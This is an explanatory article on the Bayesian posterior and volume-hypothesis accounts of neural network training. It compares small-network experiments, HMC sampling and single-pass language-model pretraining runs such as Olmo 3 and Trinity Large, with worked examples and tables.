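# Single-epoch pretraining and the Bayesian posterior picture of large language models

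## Posteriors over functions, and how language models are pretrained

A large language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. Developers start from random weights and pretrain the network by adjusting the weights over weeks or months so that it better predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word) in a very large collection of text. Later stages, such as training the model to follow instructions, start from the pretrained weights.

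Different settings of the weights can fit the same text about equally well and still behave differently on new text. One account of which setting training reaches uses Bayesian statistics, which treats learning as updating initial probabilities with evidence. Before training, random weights make some behaviours far more probable than others, and the training data then lower the probability of behaviours that fit badly. On this account, a trained network resembles a random draw from the resulting distribution, called the posterior. The closely related volume hypothesis holds that training favours functions in proportion to how much of weight space they occupy.

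Most of the direct evidence for the Bayesian account comes from small networks trained repeatedly on the same few thousand examples until they made no mistakes on them. Language models train on trillions of tokens, about once each, and never reach zero error. Researchers disagree about how much of the Bayesian account applies to language models.

### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Fix a network's architecture and a rule for drawing its starting weights, typically independent draws from a bell curve with the tails cut off. Every setting of the weights makes the network compute some function from inputs to outputs, and many settings compute the same one. The prior over functions, P(f), is the probability that a random draw of the weights yields the function f. The likelihood, P(S | f), is the probability that f assigns to the training data S. The posterior is the prior reweighted by the likelihood:

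P(f | S) = P(S | f) × P(f) / P(S)

The denominator P(S) is the sum of P(S | f) × P(f) over all functions f, and it makes the posterior probabilities add up to one.

Suppose a tiny network takes one of three inputs, A, B or C, and answers 0 or 1. Suppose also that random weights yield only four functions. The training data consist of two observations, one showing that the right answer for A is 1 and the other showing the same for B, and include nothing about C.

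| Function | Answers on A, B, C | Prior | Posterior with 0-1 likelihood | Posterior with cross-entropy likelihood | Cross-entropy posterior after a third observation, A → 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Always 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| 1 except on C | 1, 1, 0 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| 1 except on B | 1, 0, 1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

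The 0-1 likelihood is 1 for a function that gets every training example right and 0 for any other. It rules out "always 0", which had the highest prior probability, and "1 except on B". The two remaining functions both fit the data perfectly, so they keep their prior ratio of 2.5 to 1. The Bayesian model average, which averages the predictions of all functions weighted by the posterior, gives a probability of 0.71 that the answer for C is 1. A single function drawn from the posterior answers either 1 or 0.

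The cross-entropy likelihood needs no exact fit. Each function now outputs probabilities, and the likelihood is the product of the probabilities it gave to the answers that occurred. The cross-entropy columns assume that every function puts 0.9 on its preferred answer and 0.1 on the other. In logarithms the arithmetic becomes a sum:

ln P(f | S) = ln P(f) − n × L(f) + constant

Here n is the number of observations and L(f) is the average loss, the mean negative log probability that f gives the right answer. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. On each of the first two observations, the loss is 2.3 nats for "always 0" and only 0.1 for "always 1". The prior favored "always 0" over "always 1" by 0.9 nats, which a single one of these observations more than cancels. When some function fits the data exactly, raising the cross-entropy likelihood to a high power brings the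 resulting posterior close to the 0-1 posterior.

In the last column, a third observation gives the answer for A as 0, contradicting the first. Each of the four functions now gets at least one observation wrong, so the 0-1 likelihood is zero for all of them, P(S) is zero, and the posterior is undefined. The cross-entropy posterior shifts only a little. This difference matters for text, where the same few words often have different continuations in different documents.

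### The evidence from small networks

Most neural networks learn by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) or a variant of it, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to lower the loss on a small batch of examples. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared the probability that SGD finds a given function with that function's posterior probability. They turned standard datasets into two-way classification tasks, such as telling odd handwritten digits from even ones, usually with 10,000 training items and 100 test items. For each setting they trained between 10,000 and 1,000,000 networks from fresh random weights. They stopped each network after the first epoch (complete pass over the training data) that ended with zero training error, and discarded runs that never reached it. Since all the remaining networks agree on the training set, they defined each function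 by its answers on the test items. With 100 test items, there are 2^100 possible functions, about 10^30. They estimated each function's probability under SGD from how often it appeared. For the posterior they used a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions that random networks approach as their layers grow infinitely wide, which let them compute the probabilities without training any networks.

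On the digit task, with two hidden layers of 1,024 units and a squared-error loss, the two sets of probabilities typically agreed to within a factor of ten for functions whose probabilities were many orders of magnitude above the average of 10^−30. The same few tens of functions carried 90% of the probability under both methods. Average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process. The correlation held for convolutional and recurrent networks and for several variants of SGD, and it tightened as the training set grew from 1,000 to 20,000 images. It broke down when 20% of the training labels were randomised. Functions that both methods found then carried 99.3% of the posterior but only 24.3% of the optimiser's probability, and test error was 13.4% against 5.8%. The proposed explanation is that the posterior no longer favours a few functions strongly enough to outweigh the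 other influences on training. Because text is unpredictable, the noisy case looks closer to language modelling, though reproducing random labels exactly is a different task from giving them sensible probabilities.

### A pretraining run

At each position in a document, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The loss at that position is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. An untrained network that spreads probability evenly over a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens would have a loss of about 12.2 nats per token. Summed over the training text, the loss is minus the logarithm of the text's likelihood, so reducing it raises the likelihood, which is one of the two factors in a posterior. The other factor, the prior, comes in, if at all, through the random starting weights and the path that training takes from them.

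Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, document one such run in unusual detail. Olmo 3 is a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which published the training data, intermediate checkpoints and final weights. Each weight update for the 32-billion-parameter version used a batch of about 8 million tokens, in sequences of 8,192. The learning rate, which sets the size of each step, rose over the first 2,000 updates to a peak of 6 × 10^−4 and then fell along a cosine curve towards a tenth of that. The team planned the schedule to last one epoch, 5.93 trillion tokens, but stopped at 5.5 trillion, after roughly two-thirds of a million updates. Two short stages followed, one on 100 billion tokens of selected mathematics, code and question-answering material and one on long documents.

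Batches can be much larger. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on 17 trillion tokens in batches of about 100 million, rising to 134 million partway through, which works out at only about 140,000 updates. The developers also divided the data mix into three phases, with more code, mathematics and science in the later ones. Unlike 10,000 shuffled digits, then, a language model's training set is not a uniform sample from one fixed source.

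Trinity Large, like many recent models, is a mixture of experts. Most of its layers contain many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a routing step sends each token through only a few of them. Such a model has two sizes, its total number of parameters and the much smaller number active for any one token, and the number of tokens per parameter depends heavily on which one is used. *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) gives both sizes for another model of this kind, along with a planned token count. The figures for Qwen3-30B-A3B, from Alibaba Cloud, come second-hand from *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026). The ratios in the last two columns are simple divisions.

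| Model | Pretraining tokens | Total parameters | Active parameters | Tokens per total parameter | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | 5.5 trillion | 32 billion | 32 billion | 170 | 170 |
| Trinity Large | 17 trillion | 400 billion | 13 billion | 43 | 1,300 |
| Solar Open | 20 trillion (planned) | 102.6 billion | 12 billion | 195 | 1,700 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | about 36 trillion | 30.5 billion | 3.3 billion | 1,200 | 11,000 |

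The number of active parameters determines how much computation each token takes. To judge how firmly the data constrain the weights, it is safer to divide the number of training tokens by the total number of parameters, because the data have to set every weight and each expert trains on only part of the text. In Trinity Large, each token passes through 4 of the 256 routed experts in a layer, so if the routing is balanced, each expert trains on one token in 64, or about 270 billion of the 17 trillion.

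### Why "one epoch" is approximate

Strict single-pass training uses each example for only one update. Pretraining comes close to this, but the text contains repeated passages and developers deliberately repeat some of it.

The web portion of the Olmo 3 data began as 38.7 billion documents. Removing exact copies left 12.8 billion, and removing near-copies left 9.8 billion. The team searched for near-copies separately within 32 portions of the data, so pairs split across portions may have survived. A further step removed repeated passages of 500 bytes or more, which cut the text by another 14%. The team then sorted web documents by topic and estimated quality, dropped many of the worst, and included the best up to seven times. In an example from Ettinger and colleagues, the bottom 40% of documents are dropped and the top 5% appear seven times each. The "epoch" of 5.93 trillion tokens is one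 pass over this final mix, so the model sees some documents more than once. The stage after pretraining reuses some of the same high-quality material.

Rewording also makes it harder to count passes over the data. The data for Trinity Large included more than 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text, about 6.5 trillion of them made by rephrasing good web pages, for instance as questions and answers. Two rewordings of one page carry much the same information, but they share no long passages, so a duplicate filter would let both through. Sirovatka and colleagues drew their 17 trillion tokens from a mix of 20 trillion, so by token count alone the run was less than one full pass.

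An older set of models shows how much the number of passes over the training data depends on how the data is cleaned. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained sixteen models of up to 12 billion parameters, half on a public collection called the Pile and half on a copy with near-duplicates removed. Every model was trained on about 300 billion tokens, which is less than one pass over the original Pile (334 billion tokens) and about one and a half passes over the cleaned copy (207 billion). Biderman and colleagues found no evidence that the second pass harmed benchmark scores. Even the models trained on the original Pile were trained on a good deal of text more than once, because it contains duplicates and deliberately oversamples some sources.

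### Two senses of "limited by data"

Researchers describe language models as limited by data in two senses, and one can hold without the other. The counting sense compares tokens with parameters. If tokens heavily outnumber parameters, the data constrain the weights and the model cannot fit the data perfectly. A network with more parameters than training labels is overparameterised, and can usually fit the labels exactly in many different ways. Olmo 3 32B's weights, trained at 16 bits each, hold 512 billion bits. That is less than a tenth of a bit for each of its 5.5 trillion training tokens, far below even a good reader's uncertainty about the next word. Trinity Large has about 0.4 bits per token, which is still too little to reproduce its training text.

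In the scaling sense, a model is limited by data if extra tokens would lower its loss more than extra parameters would. The usual yardstick is about 20 tokens per parameter, which Hoffmann and colleagues recommended in 2022 for dividing a fixed computing budget between a larger model and a longer run. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) applies it to active parameters, so a mixture of experts with 1 billion active parameters gets 20 billion tokens. A model trained on 10 tokens per parameter would be limited by data in this sense, even though it would have far more tokens than parameters.

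All four models in the table are well above the recommended ratio of training tokens to parameters, Olmo 3 32B by a factor of eight, so extra parameters should have lowered their loss more than extra tokens. Developers accept this because a smaller model is cheaper to run after training. The comparison is less clear for mixtures of experts because it depends on which parameters are counted. Trinity Large has 65 times the recommended ratio if only active parameters are counted, and about twice if all are.

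Small research models can have closer to one training token per parameter. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) studies a series of models with about 80 million active parameters trained on 1.6 billion tokens, the recommended 20 tokens per active parameter. The largest mixture of experts in the series has 765 million parameters in total, or about two tokens per parameter, and fewer distinct tokens per parameter when the training text is repeated. The paper's main finding is that mixtures of experts overfit more to repeated data. The ratio of tokens to parameters is therefore a poor guide to how tightly the data constrain a model unless it counts only distinct tokens and includes the parameters of every expert.

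### Where the two settings differ

The networks of Mingard and colleagues and a model like Olmo 3 both start from random weights and learn by gradient descent on small batches, but they differ in nearly everything that made the comparison with a posterior straightforward.

The small networks trained on the same items repeatedly, so for them S in the formula is a fixed set that every update draws on. In a single pass, most batches consist of text the model has not seen and will not see again. One can still write down a posterior given all the text, but no training step goes back to check the weights against all of it.

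Pretraining also stops under a different condition. Mingard and colleagues discarded networks that failed to reach zero training error, a criterion no language model would meet. A pretraining run ends when the planned tokens run out, or sooner, and the final weights depend on how far the learning rate has fallen by then. This dependence made it hard for the Olmo team to judge their models mid-run. They had the resources to lower the learning rate to zero at intervals and test the 7-billion-parameter model, but for the larger one they averaged the weights of four checkpoints taken 1,000 updates apart. Because training stops before convergence, it is unclear which posterior, if any, the weights resemble.

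The 0-1 likelihood, which is zero for any function that doesn't fit the training data exactly, works for clean digits but is zero for every language model. Any posterior over language models therefore has to use the cross-entropy likelihood, under which functions that make errors keep some probability and larger errors reduce it more.

The balance of data and parameters is also reversed. The digit network has about 1.85 million parameters for 10,000 training labels, or 185 parameters per label, while Olmo 3 32B has about 170 training tokens per parameter. The difference in information is even larger, because a binary label carries at most one bit and a token can carry several. The prior had a large influence in the digit experiment because 10^30 functions fit the digits perfectly, but it may not have as much influence among language models.

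Repeating the experiment directly on a full-size language model isn't feasible. The model's function gives a probability for every token in every possible context, and two runs will practically never produce the same function, so counting how often each one appears would not work. The runs would also be too expensive. Ettinger and colleagues put the computing cost of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, including the later training stages, at about $2.75 million. At that price, 10,000 runs, the low end of Mingard and colleagues' range, would cost about $27.5 billion.

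## The view that pretraining still samples from a posterior

Someone can accept every difference between a digit classifier and a language model and still hold that pretraining ends near a draw from a posterior. The posterior depends on the training text only through the probability each function assigns to it, not on how many times the optimiser visited each passage. Training in a single pass therefore changes the procedure but not the posterior. A cross-entropy likelihood can also accommodate unpredictable text. A network that stopped training early might resemble a sample from a tempered posterior, in which the likelihood is raised to a power below one so that the data count for less. Whether trained weights follow such a distribution is an empirical question.

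The argument for this view is that simple functions take up more volume in weight space than complex ones. A function that ignores most of its input leaves many weights free to take almost any value, while an intricate function needs many weights set precisely. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) reviews evidence that the chance of random weights producing a given function falls roughly exponentially with the function's complexity. Small differences in width also compound over millions of weights. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (Fan, Sandlund and Ko, 2025) points out that a region twice as wide in each of N directions has 2^N times the volume. With 31 million weights, a region only 1% wider in every direction has about 10^134,000 times the volume.

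If the architecture is already this heavily biased toward simple functions, the optimiser doesn't also need a bias toward functions that work well on new data. It only has to lower the loss and then choose fairly among low-loss weights. Supporters disagree mainly about what "fairly" has to mean.

### Versions of the volume hypothesis

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, set out several versions. The strong version is that training samples from the Bayesian posterior. If ρ(θ) is the probability density of the starting weights and L(θ) is the total training loss, the chance of finishing at weights θ would be proportional to

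ρ(θ) × exp(−L(θ))

Two settings of the weights with the same loss and the same density at initialization would then be equally likely, whatever path led to them. One kind of low-loss solution would be more likely than another only if it filled more of weight space.

Scherlis and Belrose think this is probably false for real networks, and they give a toy case in which it fails. Near a minimum, the loss rises steeply in some directions and gently in others. Plain gradient descent approaches the minimum exponentially in each direction, at a rate proportional to the steepness. Suppose one direction is 100 times as steep as another, and the starting weights have a variance of 1 in both. By the time training has cut the variance in the steep direction to 1/22,000, the variance in the gentle direction is still 0.9. A posterior with enough data to cut the steep direction's variance by the same amount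 would have a variance of about 1/220 in the gentle direction. Training therefore leaves the weights far more spread out along gentle directions than the posterior would.

Adding equal random noise in every direction, as stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics does, can in principle make training sample from the posterior, but only after unrealistically long runs. The noise that ordinary SGD gets from its small batches doesn't achieve this, because it is stronger in steeper directions.

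The basin version drops the claim that training samples fairly at this small scale. A basin is the region of weight space from which training flows towards a particular low-loss region. The chance of ending in a low-loss region is proportional to the prior probability of its basin, however the weights spread out inside it. Scherlis and Belrose find this reasonable. If training itself involves no randomness, it is close to true by definition, because a run ends in a region exactly when it starts in that region's basin. The substantive claims are that the large basins belong to simple functions and that one can judge a basin's size from the volume around the trained weights.

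They also endorse a version that allows some unfairness but limits its size. Take two regions of weight space, A and B, with equally low training loss. The odds of finishing in A rather than B split into two terms:

ln [P(A) / P(B)] = ln [V(A) / V(B)] + ln [D(A) / D(B)]

V is a region's probability under the starting distribution, and D is the average factor by which training has raised the probability density inside it. Before training, D is 1 everywhere, so the odds depend only on volume. The strong version makes the D term zero for regions with equal loss. The weaker version requires only that the volume term stays larger than the D term until the end of training. If A started with 10^1000 times the volume of B, and D ended up 10^300 times as large for B as for A, then A would still be 10^700 times as likely.

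This last version may be the easiest to defend for language models, because it allows for bias in the optimiser. But that bias can also compound across millions of directions, as it does in the toy case, so a volume ratio with thousands of zeros doesn't guarantee that volume outweighs it.

### Measuring the volume around a trained network

To measure V, Scherlis and Belrose estimated the probability that weights drawn at random from the starting distribution would behave almost exactly like a given trained network. Their cutoff was an average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of 0.01 nats. KL divergence is zero when two networks assign the same probabilities and grows as their predictions differ more.

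Starting from the trained weights, the program picks a random direction in weight space and searches for the distance r at which the divergence reaches the cutoff. Repeating this for many directions gives the outline of a region around the trained weights. With N weights, the ordinary volume of the region is a known constant times the average of r^N over directions. Scherlis and Belrose replaced ordinary volume with probability under the starting distribution, because ordinary volume is often infinite. In their digit classifier, for example, some pixels are never used in the test images, so the weights attached to those pixels can grow without limit without changing its outputs on those images.

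Scherlis and Belrose estimated the probability at about one in 10^(3.6 × 10^8) for a Pythia language model with about 31 million parameters. They compare it to correctly guessing one specific atom in the observable universe 4.5 million times in a row.

The true probability is probably larger than the estimate, perhaps much larger. Because the formula raises each distance to the power N, a direction that extends only slightly further counts for vastly more in the average. A few rare, long directions hold nearly all the volume, and a sample of 1,000 directions will almost certainly miss them. To find more of them, Scherlis and Belrose sampled more heavily along weights whose gradients had been small during training, then corrected the formula for the uneven sampling. This raised the estimate by far more than extra samples plausibly could. Large overestimates are very unlikely, since the chance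 of overshooting by m orders of magnitude is at most one in 10^m. The method also counts only points that a straight line can reach without crossing the cutoff, so it leaves out any other parts of the region. Scherlis and Belrose say they do not know how close their estimates are to the true values.

They then applied the method to checkpoints from the Pythia model's training. The volume dropped sharply at first and then declined smoothly and roughly exponentially. They had predicted a decline, because a network that has learned more takes more information to specify. But we would expect a decline under nearly any account of learning. A network that has learned thousands of facts about English has less freedom in its weights than one that hasn't, whether or not training samples solutions in proportion to their volume.

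Their image experiment comes closer to testing the hypothesis, because it compares a good solution with a bad one. They trained two copies of a 3.4-million-parameter classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten categories. One copy's loss had an extra term that rewarded wrong answers on a separate "poison" set of images. Both copies reached low loss on the normal training images, but the poisoned one did worse on new images. It also ended with the smaller estimated volume, as the hypothesis predicts. For much of training, though, the poisoned network had the larger volume. Its volume fell below the other's only at around 30,000 steps, when its performance on new images and on the poison images diverged. At the end of training, the difference appeared even when Scherlis and Belrose measured volume on the ordinary training images, on which the two networks behaved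 alike.

The poisoned network shows that a solution that generalises badly can occupy less space than one that generalises well. But the developers had to change the training objective to produce it, so the comparison doesn't show how often ordinary training would reach either solution. Testing the hypothesis directly would require measuring the volume of starting weights that lead to each outcome. Scherlis and Belrose suggest doing this in later work, and they write that confirming or refuting any specific version of the hypothesis will take more research. They tested one language model, about a thousandth the size of Olmo 3 32B, and measured its behaviour on only 20 passages of text.

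### Sampling the posterior directly

Another approach is to compute the posterior by brute force and compare it with what SGD finds. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, did this for modest image and text classifiers. They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which simulates a particle sliding over the posterior's landscape and records its position at intervals. If the simulation runs long enough, the recorded positions are samples from the posterior. They ran three independent chains from different random weights on 40,960 CIFAR-10 images and kept 240 samples from each chain. Every sample took about 70,000 steps, and each step used the whole training set, so the total computation equalled more than 60 million epochs of ordinary training.

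On ordinary test images, the paper's posterior samples generalised better than networks trained by SGD. Some readers have taken the paper as evidence of the opposite, which would be a problem for the view that pretraining samples from a posterior. The table compares the averaged predictions of the HMC samples with the predictions of a single SGD network and the averaged predictions of 50 separately trained SGD networks.

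| | HMC average | One SGD network | 50 SGD networks, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary test images | 89.6% | 83.4% | 88.5% |
| Accuracy on corrupted test images | 70.9% | 71.0% | 77.0% |
| Same top answer as HMC, ordinary images | 94.0% (one chain against the other two) | 85.5% | 91.5% |
| Same top answer as HMC, corrupted images | 86.0% (one chain against the other two) | 72.0% | 79.3% |

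HMC also beat SGD on a text task, classifying film reviews as positive or negative. It fell behind only on images corrupted by noise, blur and similar damage. There the HMC average roughly matched a single SGD network over all levels of damage, did worse at the most severe levels, and trailed the 50 averaged networks by six points.

The comparison between HMC and the 50 SGD networks is the most relevant to the sampling view, because if each SGD run were a draw from the posterior, averaging 50 of them should come close to the Bayesian model average. On ordinary images it comes fairly close, although the HMC chains agree with one another more often than with the SGD average. On corrupted images the gap is wider, and the SGD networks are clearly more robust. Part of the gap could come from the prior. Izmailov and colleagues used a bell curve of the same width for every weight, which may not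 match the distribution from which SGD's starting weights are drawn.

A defender of the posterior view can also question whether the chains sampled the posterior. Izmailov and colleagues checked this with a statistic called R-hat, which compares the variation between chains with the variation within them. Values near 1 mean the chains agree. For predictions, 91% of the values were below 1.1 on CIFAR-10, and 98% were on the film reviews. For individual weights, most values were small but some were very large, and Izmailov and colleagues concluded that the chains were sampling from different distributions in weight space.

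The defender argues that the posterior is a distribution over weights, and a simple function has high probability because it occupies a large volume of weight space. If the chains jump between regions without spending time in each in proportion to its size, the average overcounts small regions, which are expected to generalise badly. The poor results on corrupted images would then be due to faulty sampling.

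Poor mixing in weight space doesn't show that the chains sampled functions in the wrong proportions. Swapping two hidden units, along with their connections, changes the weights but not the function, so every network has an enormous number of equivalent copies. Chains confined to different copies would have different weights but could still visit functions in the right proportions. Agreement between the chains' predictions doesn't prove that the sampling was correct, because all three chains could have missed the same large region. Izmailov and colleagues acknowledge that no check can rule this out.

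The later analysis in *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2022) gives the defender some support. It uses the same HMC samples but reports each chain's accuracy on the corrupted images. The chains differed by up to 8% on some kinds of corruption, well beyond the variation within a chain, and one chain was less robust than the other two on every kind tested. The sampling was therefore imperfect for predictions too, on the same images where HMC did badly. Neither analysis measures the size of the regions the chains visited, so it remains unclear whether better sampling would have improved the HMC average.

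Even perfect sampling from the posterior need not perform best on corrupted images. Bayesian averaging is the best strategy on average when the prior is right and the test data come from the same source as the training data, but corrupted photographs come from a different source. The results are consistent with a posterior that works well on familiar data and an optimiser that only roughly samples from it.

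### Tests with more data, and on sequences

Experiments on the volume hypothesis had produced conflicting results. In one set, researchers drew random weights until a network fit all its training data, and the resulting networks did worse than those trained by SGD. That method is only practical with a few dozen examples. Experiments with more data and a different technique supported the hypothesis. Pakman and colleagues tested whether the amount of data explained the conflict.

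They used small image classifiers with about 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each fixed at +1 or −1, so volume becomes a count of weight settings. Their algorithm takes a random walk through the settings and steers away from combinations of training and test accuracy that it has already visited often. The amount of steering shows how common each combination is. From this they worked out the test accuracy of a typical setting that fits all the training data, and compared it with the accuracy of networks trained by gradient descent.

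Given 30 handwritten digits, a typical perfect fit by their smallest network had 28.5% accuracy on new digits, compared with 55.9% after SGD. With 600 digits, the accuracies were 75.0% and 81.7%. Across three architectures and two datasets, SGD's lead shrank between 30 and 300 examples in all six cases. Between 300 and 600 examples, it shrank in three cases and grew in the other three by less than the spread between runs. At 600 examples, the lead ranged from 6.7 to 11.7 percentage points.

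The experiment doesn't justify extending the trend to trillions of tokens, although doing so would favour the posterior view. As data accumulate, all methods that fit them well tend towards the same accuracy, so we would expect the lead to shrink even if SGD were not sampling by volume. Pakman and colleagues say they aimed to isolate geometric effects, not to model large-scale training.

Fan and colleagues studied how adding data changes the volumes, again by measuring distances along random directions, but to the point where training loss crossed a threshold. They trained networks on small and large portions of the same dataset and measured the region around each network using the loss on the small portion. On handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, the networks trained on little data occupied the largest regions and generalised worst. Better solutions existed, but in regions so small that training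 on the small portion never found them. Adding data shrinks the regions around poor solutions faster, until the regions around good ones are relatively large. On two other tasks, a spiral-shaped classification problem and arithmetic with remainders, training found solutions in smaller regions than those of some alternatives. Fan and colleagues suggest that many small regions of the same kind could add up to a large total, which would make these results consistent with the hypothesis, though their method can't count the regions.

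Neither of these studies involved language. *High entropy advantage in neural networks generalizability* (2026) covers four tasks, including language modelling. Among weight settings with low training loss, those that fill the most space generally did better on new data than the settings SGD reached. This is good evidence that volume and generalisation go together, but weaker evidence that SGD samples by volume, since a sampler that did so would usually land among the most common settings and generalise as well as they do. The advantage was larger in narrow networks, and Pakman and colleagues note that in one of the tests it vanished once the network was wide enough.

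The experiment closest to pretraining is in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025), although it did not measure volume. The researchers trained small transformers on sequences generated afresh for every batch. In one task, each sequence consisted of balls drawn from an urn with its own mixture of colours, and the model had to predict the next ball. All the training sequences came from a fixed set of urns. A model could memorise those urns and work out which one a sequence came from, or it could allow for any possible mixture and estimate it from the balls drawn so far. Memorising gives lower loss on the training urns, but it is more complex and fails on new urns.

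With an intermediate number of urns, the models first used the general strategy and later switched to memorising. Wurgaft and colleagues reproduced this switch by giving each strategy a posterior probability that depends on its complexity and its loss, much like ln P(f) − n × L(f) in the earlier formula. When n is small, the simpler strategy is more probable. As n grows, the difference in loss eventually outweighs the difference in complexity. With three fitted parameters, the calculation predicted the models' outputs almost perfectly throughout training, including under conditions not used for the fitting.

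The training regime resembles a language model's in that no sequence repeats and the next ball is never certain. But the researchers supplied the two candidate strategies, whereas a prior over functions covers everything the architecture can compute. Their calculation also treats one network's output as a weighted average of the two strategies. If training sampled from a posterior, each run would instead produce a single function, and the probabilities would appear only in how often different runs produced each one.

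## The view that one pass over fresh data makes the posterior unnecessary

Networks that train many times on the same small dataset tend to become overconfident, giving probabilities near 1 to answers that are often wrong. Researchers have used Bayesian neural networks, which average the predictions of many functions, largely to correct this. Aitchison (2024), in *Why you don't overfit, and don't need Bayes*, argues that a network that trains on each example only once never becomes overconfident, so Bayesian averaging is unnecessary in pretraining. He measures overfitting by poor calibration. A model is calibrated when its probabilities match how often things happen, so that 70% of the predictions it makes with 70% confidence are right.

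The volume hypothesis, which describes where training ends up, is compatible with Aitchison's claim about what Bayesian inference could add to training. A pretrained model might resemble a sample from a posterior even if averaging over that posterior would not improve its calibration.

### From reused data to fresh data

Suppose that after a certain phrase the next word is "yes" 70% of the time and "no" the rest of the time. The phrase occurs three times in a small training set, and the next word happens to be "yes" each time. Training on the set repeatedly lowers the empirical loss:

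L_emp(w) = −(1/N) × Σ ln Q_w(y_i | x_i)

Here Q_w(y | x) is the probability that a network with weights w gives to answer y after context x, and the sum runs over the N stored examples. In the example, the loss is lowest when the network gives "yes" a probability of 1. More generally, if no context occurs twice with different answers, a flexible enough network minimises the empirical loss by giving every stored answer a probability of 1.

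A better target is the population loss, the expected loss on new examples from the true source of the data, f*:

L_pop(w; f*) = −E[ln Q_w(y | x)], with x and y coming from f*

Its minimum in the example is at 0.7. Nobody knows f*, so a Bayesian averages the population loss over all the sources that could have produced the training data S, weighting each by its posterior probability:

Σ_f P(f | S) × L_pop(w; f)

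The log loss is lowest for a network whose probabilities match those of the source. Averaging the loss over many possible sources has the same effect as drawing the answers from a blend of them, so the best network matches the blend, which is the Bayesian model average:

Q*(y | x) = Σ_f P(f | S) × f(y | x)

If the prior treats every frequency of "yes" between 0 and 1 as equally likely, then after three observations of "yes" the model average assigns "yes" a probability of 0.8. The three stored examples alone gave a probability of 1.

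Aitchison's main point is that single-pass training can optimize the population loss directly. Each new batch comes from f*, so its loss and gradient are unbiased estimates of the population loss and gradient. Suppose the network currently gives "yes" a probability of 0.9. The slope of the log loss with respect to the log odds of "yes" is −0.1 when the next word is "yes" and +0.9 when it is "no". The three stored examples all have a slope of −0.1, so repeating them keeps pushing the probability up. Over fresh examples, the average slope is 0.7 × (−0.1) + 0.3 × 0.9 = +0.2, which pushes the probability back down towards 0.7.

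Aitchison concludes that ordinary pretraining optimises the same objective as Bayesian inference, so there is "no good reason to believe" that Bayesian methods would improve the model's calibration. He notes that developers rarely use them in pretraining, and that OpenAI found the pretrained version of GPT-4 well calibrated in its next-token predictions. He still expects Bayesian methods to help where training needs many passes over the data, which was the case in the image experiments of Izmailov and colleagues.

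### The independence condition

The gradient has to be unbiased at the weights the network actually has when the batch arrives. For this, the current example must be independent of the current weights, given the true source:

(x_t, y_t) ⊥ w_t | f*

In a single pass, the weights at step t depend only on the random start and on earlier batches. Once the true source f* is fixed, knowing the weights doesn't help predict the next example. This holds only given f*, because the weights and the next example both carry information about it. Someone who didn't know f* could predict the next word better by consulting the network.

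Reusing data breaks the condition. On a second pass over an example, the weights have already moved towards the stored answer, so the loss is lower than it would be on a new example. The gradient then underestimates how much the network still has to correct.

Pretraining satisfies the condition only approximately. The Olmo 3 mix repeats some web documents, and after a document first appears, the weights depend on it. Rewording a page, as the developers of Trinity Large did, weakens this dependence but doesn't remove it. When developers change the mix of data partway through a run, the gradient is unbiased only for the current mix, so there is no single f* for the whole run. A language model is still very different from a digit classifier on its hundredth epoch, but the argument applies less well to frequently repeated text than to the rest.

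### What an unbiased gradient leaves open

An unbiased gradient points downhill on average, but training may still stop well short of a minimum. Aitchison says that gradient descent finds a local optimum of the population loss if the learning rates are small enough, but pretraining uses large learning rates for much of the run and stops before it converges. In Scherlis and Belrose's toy case, training barely reduced the variance in the direction where the loss slopes gently. Fresh data wouldn't change that, because the gradient there is small even when it is estimated accurately. The final weights can therefore reflect the random starting weights, which is one way for a prior to affect the result.

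The Bayesian average also accounts for uncertainty from limited data. Aitchison acknowledges this difference, but it weakens his conclusion more than he suggests. Single-pass training follows noisy estimates of the loss under the true source, and how close it gets to that source depends on how well it uses a limited number of them. Suppose the learner in the phrase example stores only its probability for "yes". After each fresh observation, it moves that number some fraction of the way towards 1 for "yes" or 0 for "no". This is gradient descent on squared error with an unbiased gradient at every step. The table shows three versions of this learner after three fresh observations, all "yes".

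| Starting probability | Fraction moved at each step | Probability after three observations |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 1, 1/2, 1/3 | 1.00 |
| 0.50 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.51 |
| 0.50 | 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 | 0.80 |

The learner in the top row is as overconfident as one that reused its data. The one with tiny steps has barely moved from its starting point. The learner in the bottom row exactly reproduces the Bayesian average for a uniform prior. All of them see each example once, and the starting point and step sizes act as a prior. After thousands of observations, all of them would be close to 0.7, and the choice of prior would hardly matter.

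Many phrases and facts occur only a few times in any body of text, however large. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) showed that if the frequency of the nth most common item is proportional to 1/n^α, the share of the training data made up of items that occur exactly once falls as m^(1/α − 1), where m is the size of the dataset. For single tokens in a collection of short stories, they measured α at about 1.1, which gives an exponent of about −0.1. At that rate, cutting the share to a tenth would take about 10^10 times as much data. They suggest that the ideas in text are distributed in a similar way.

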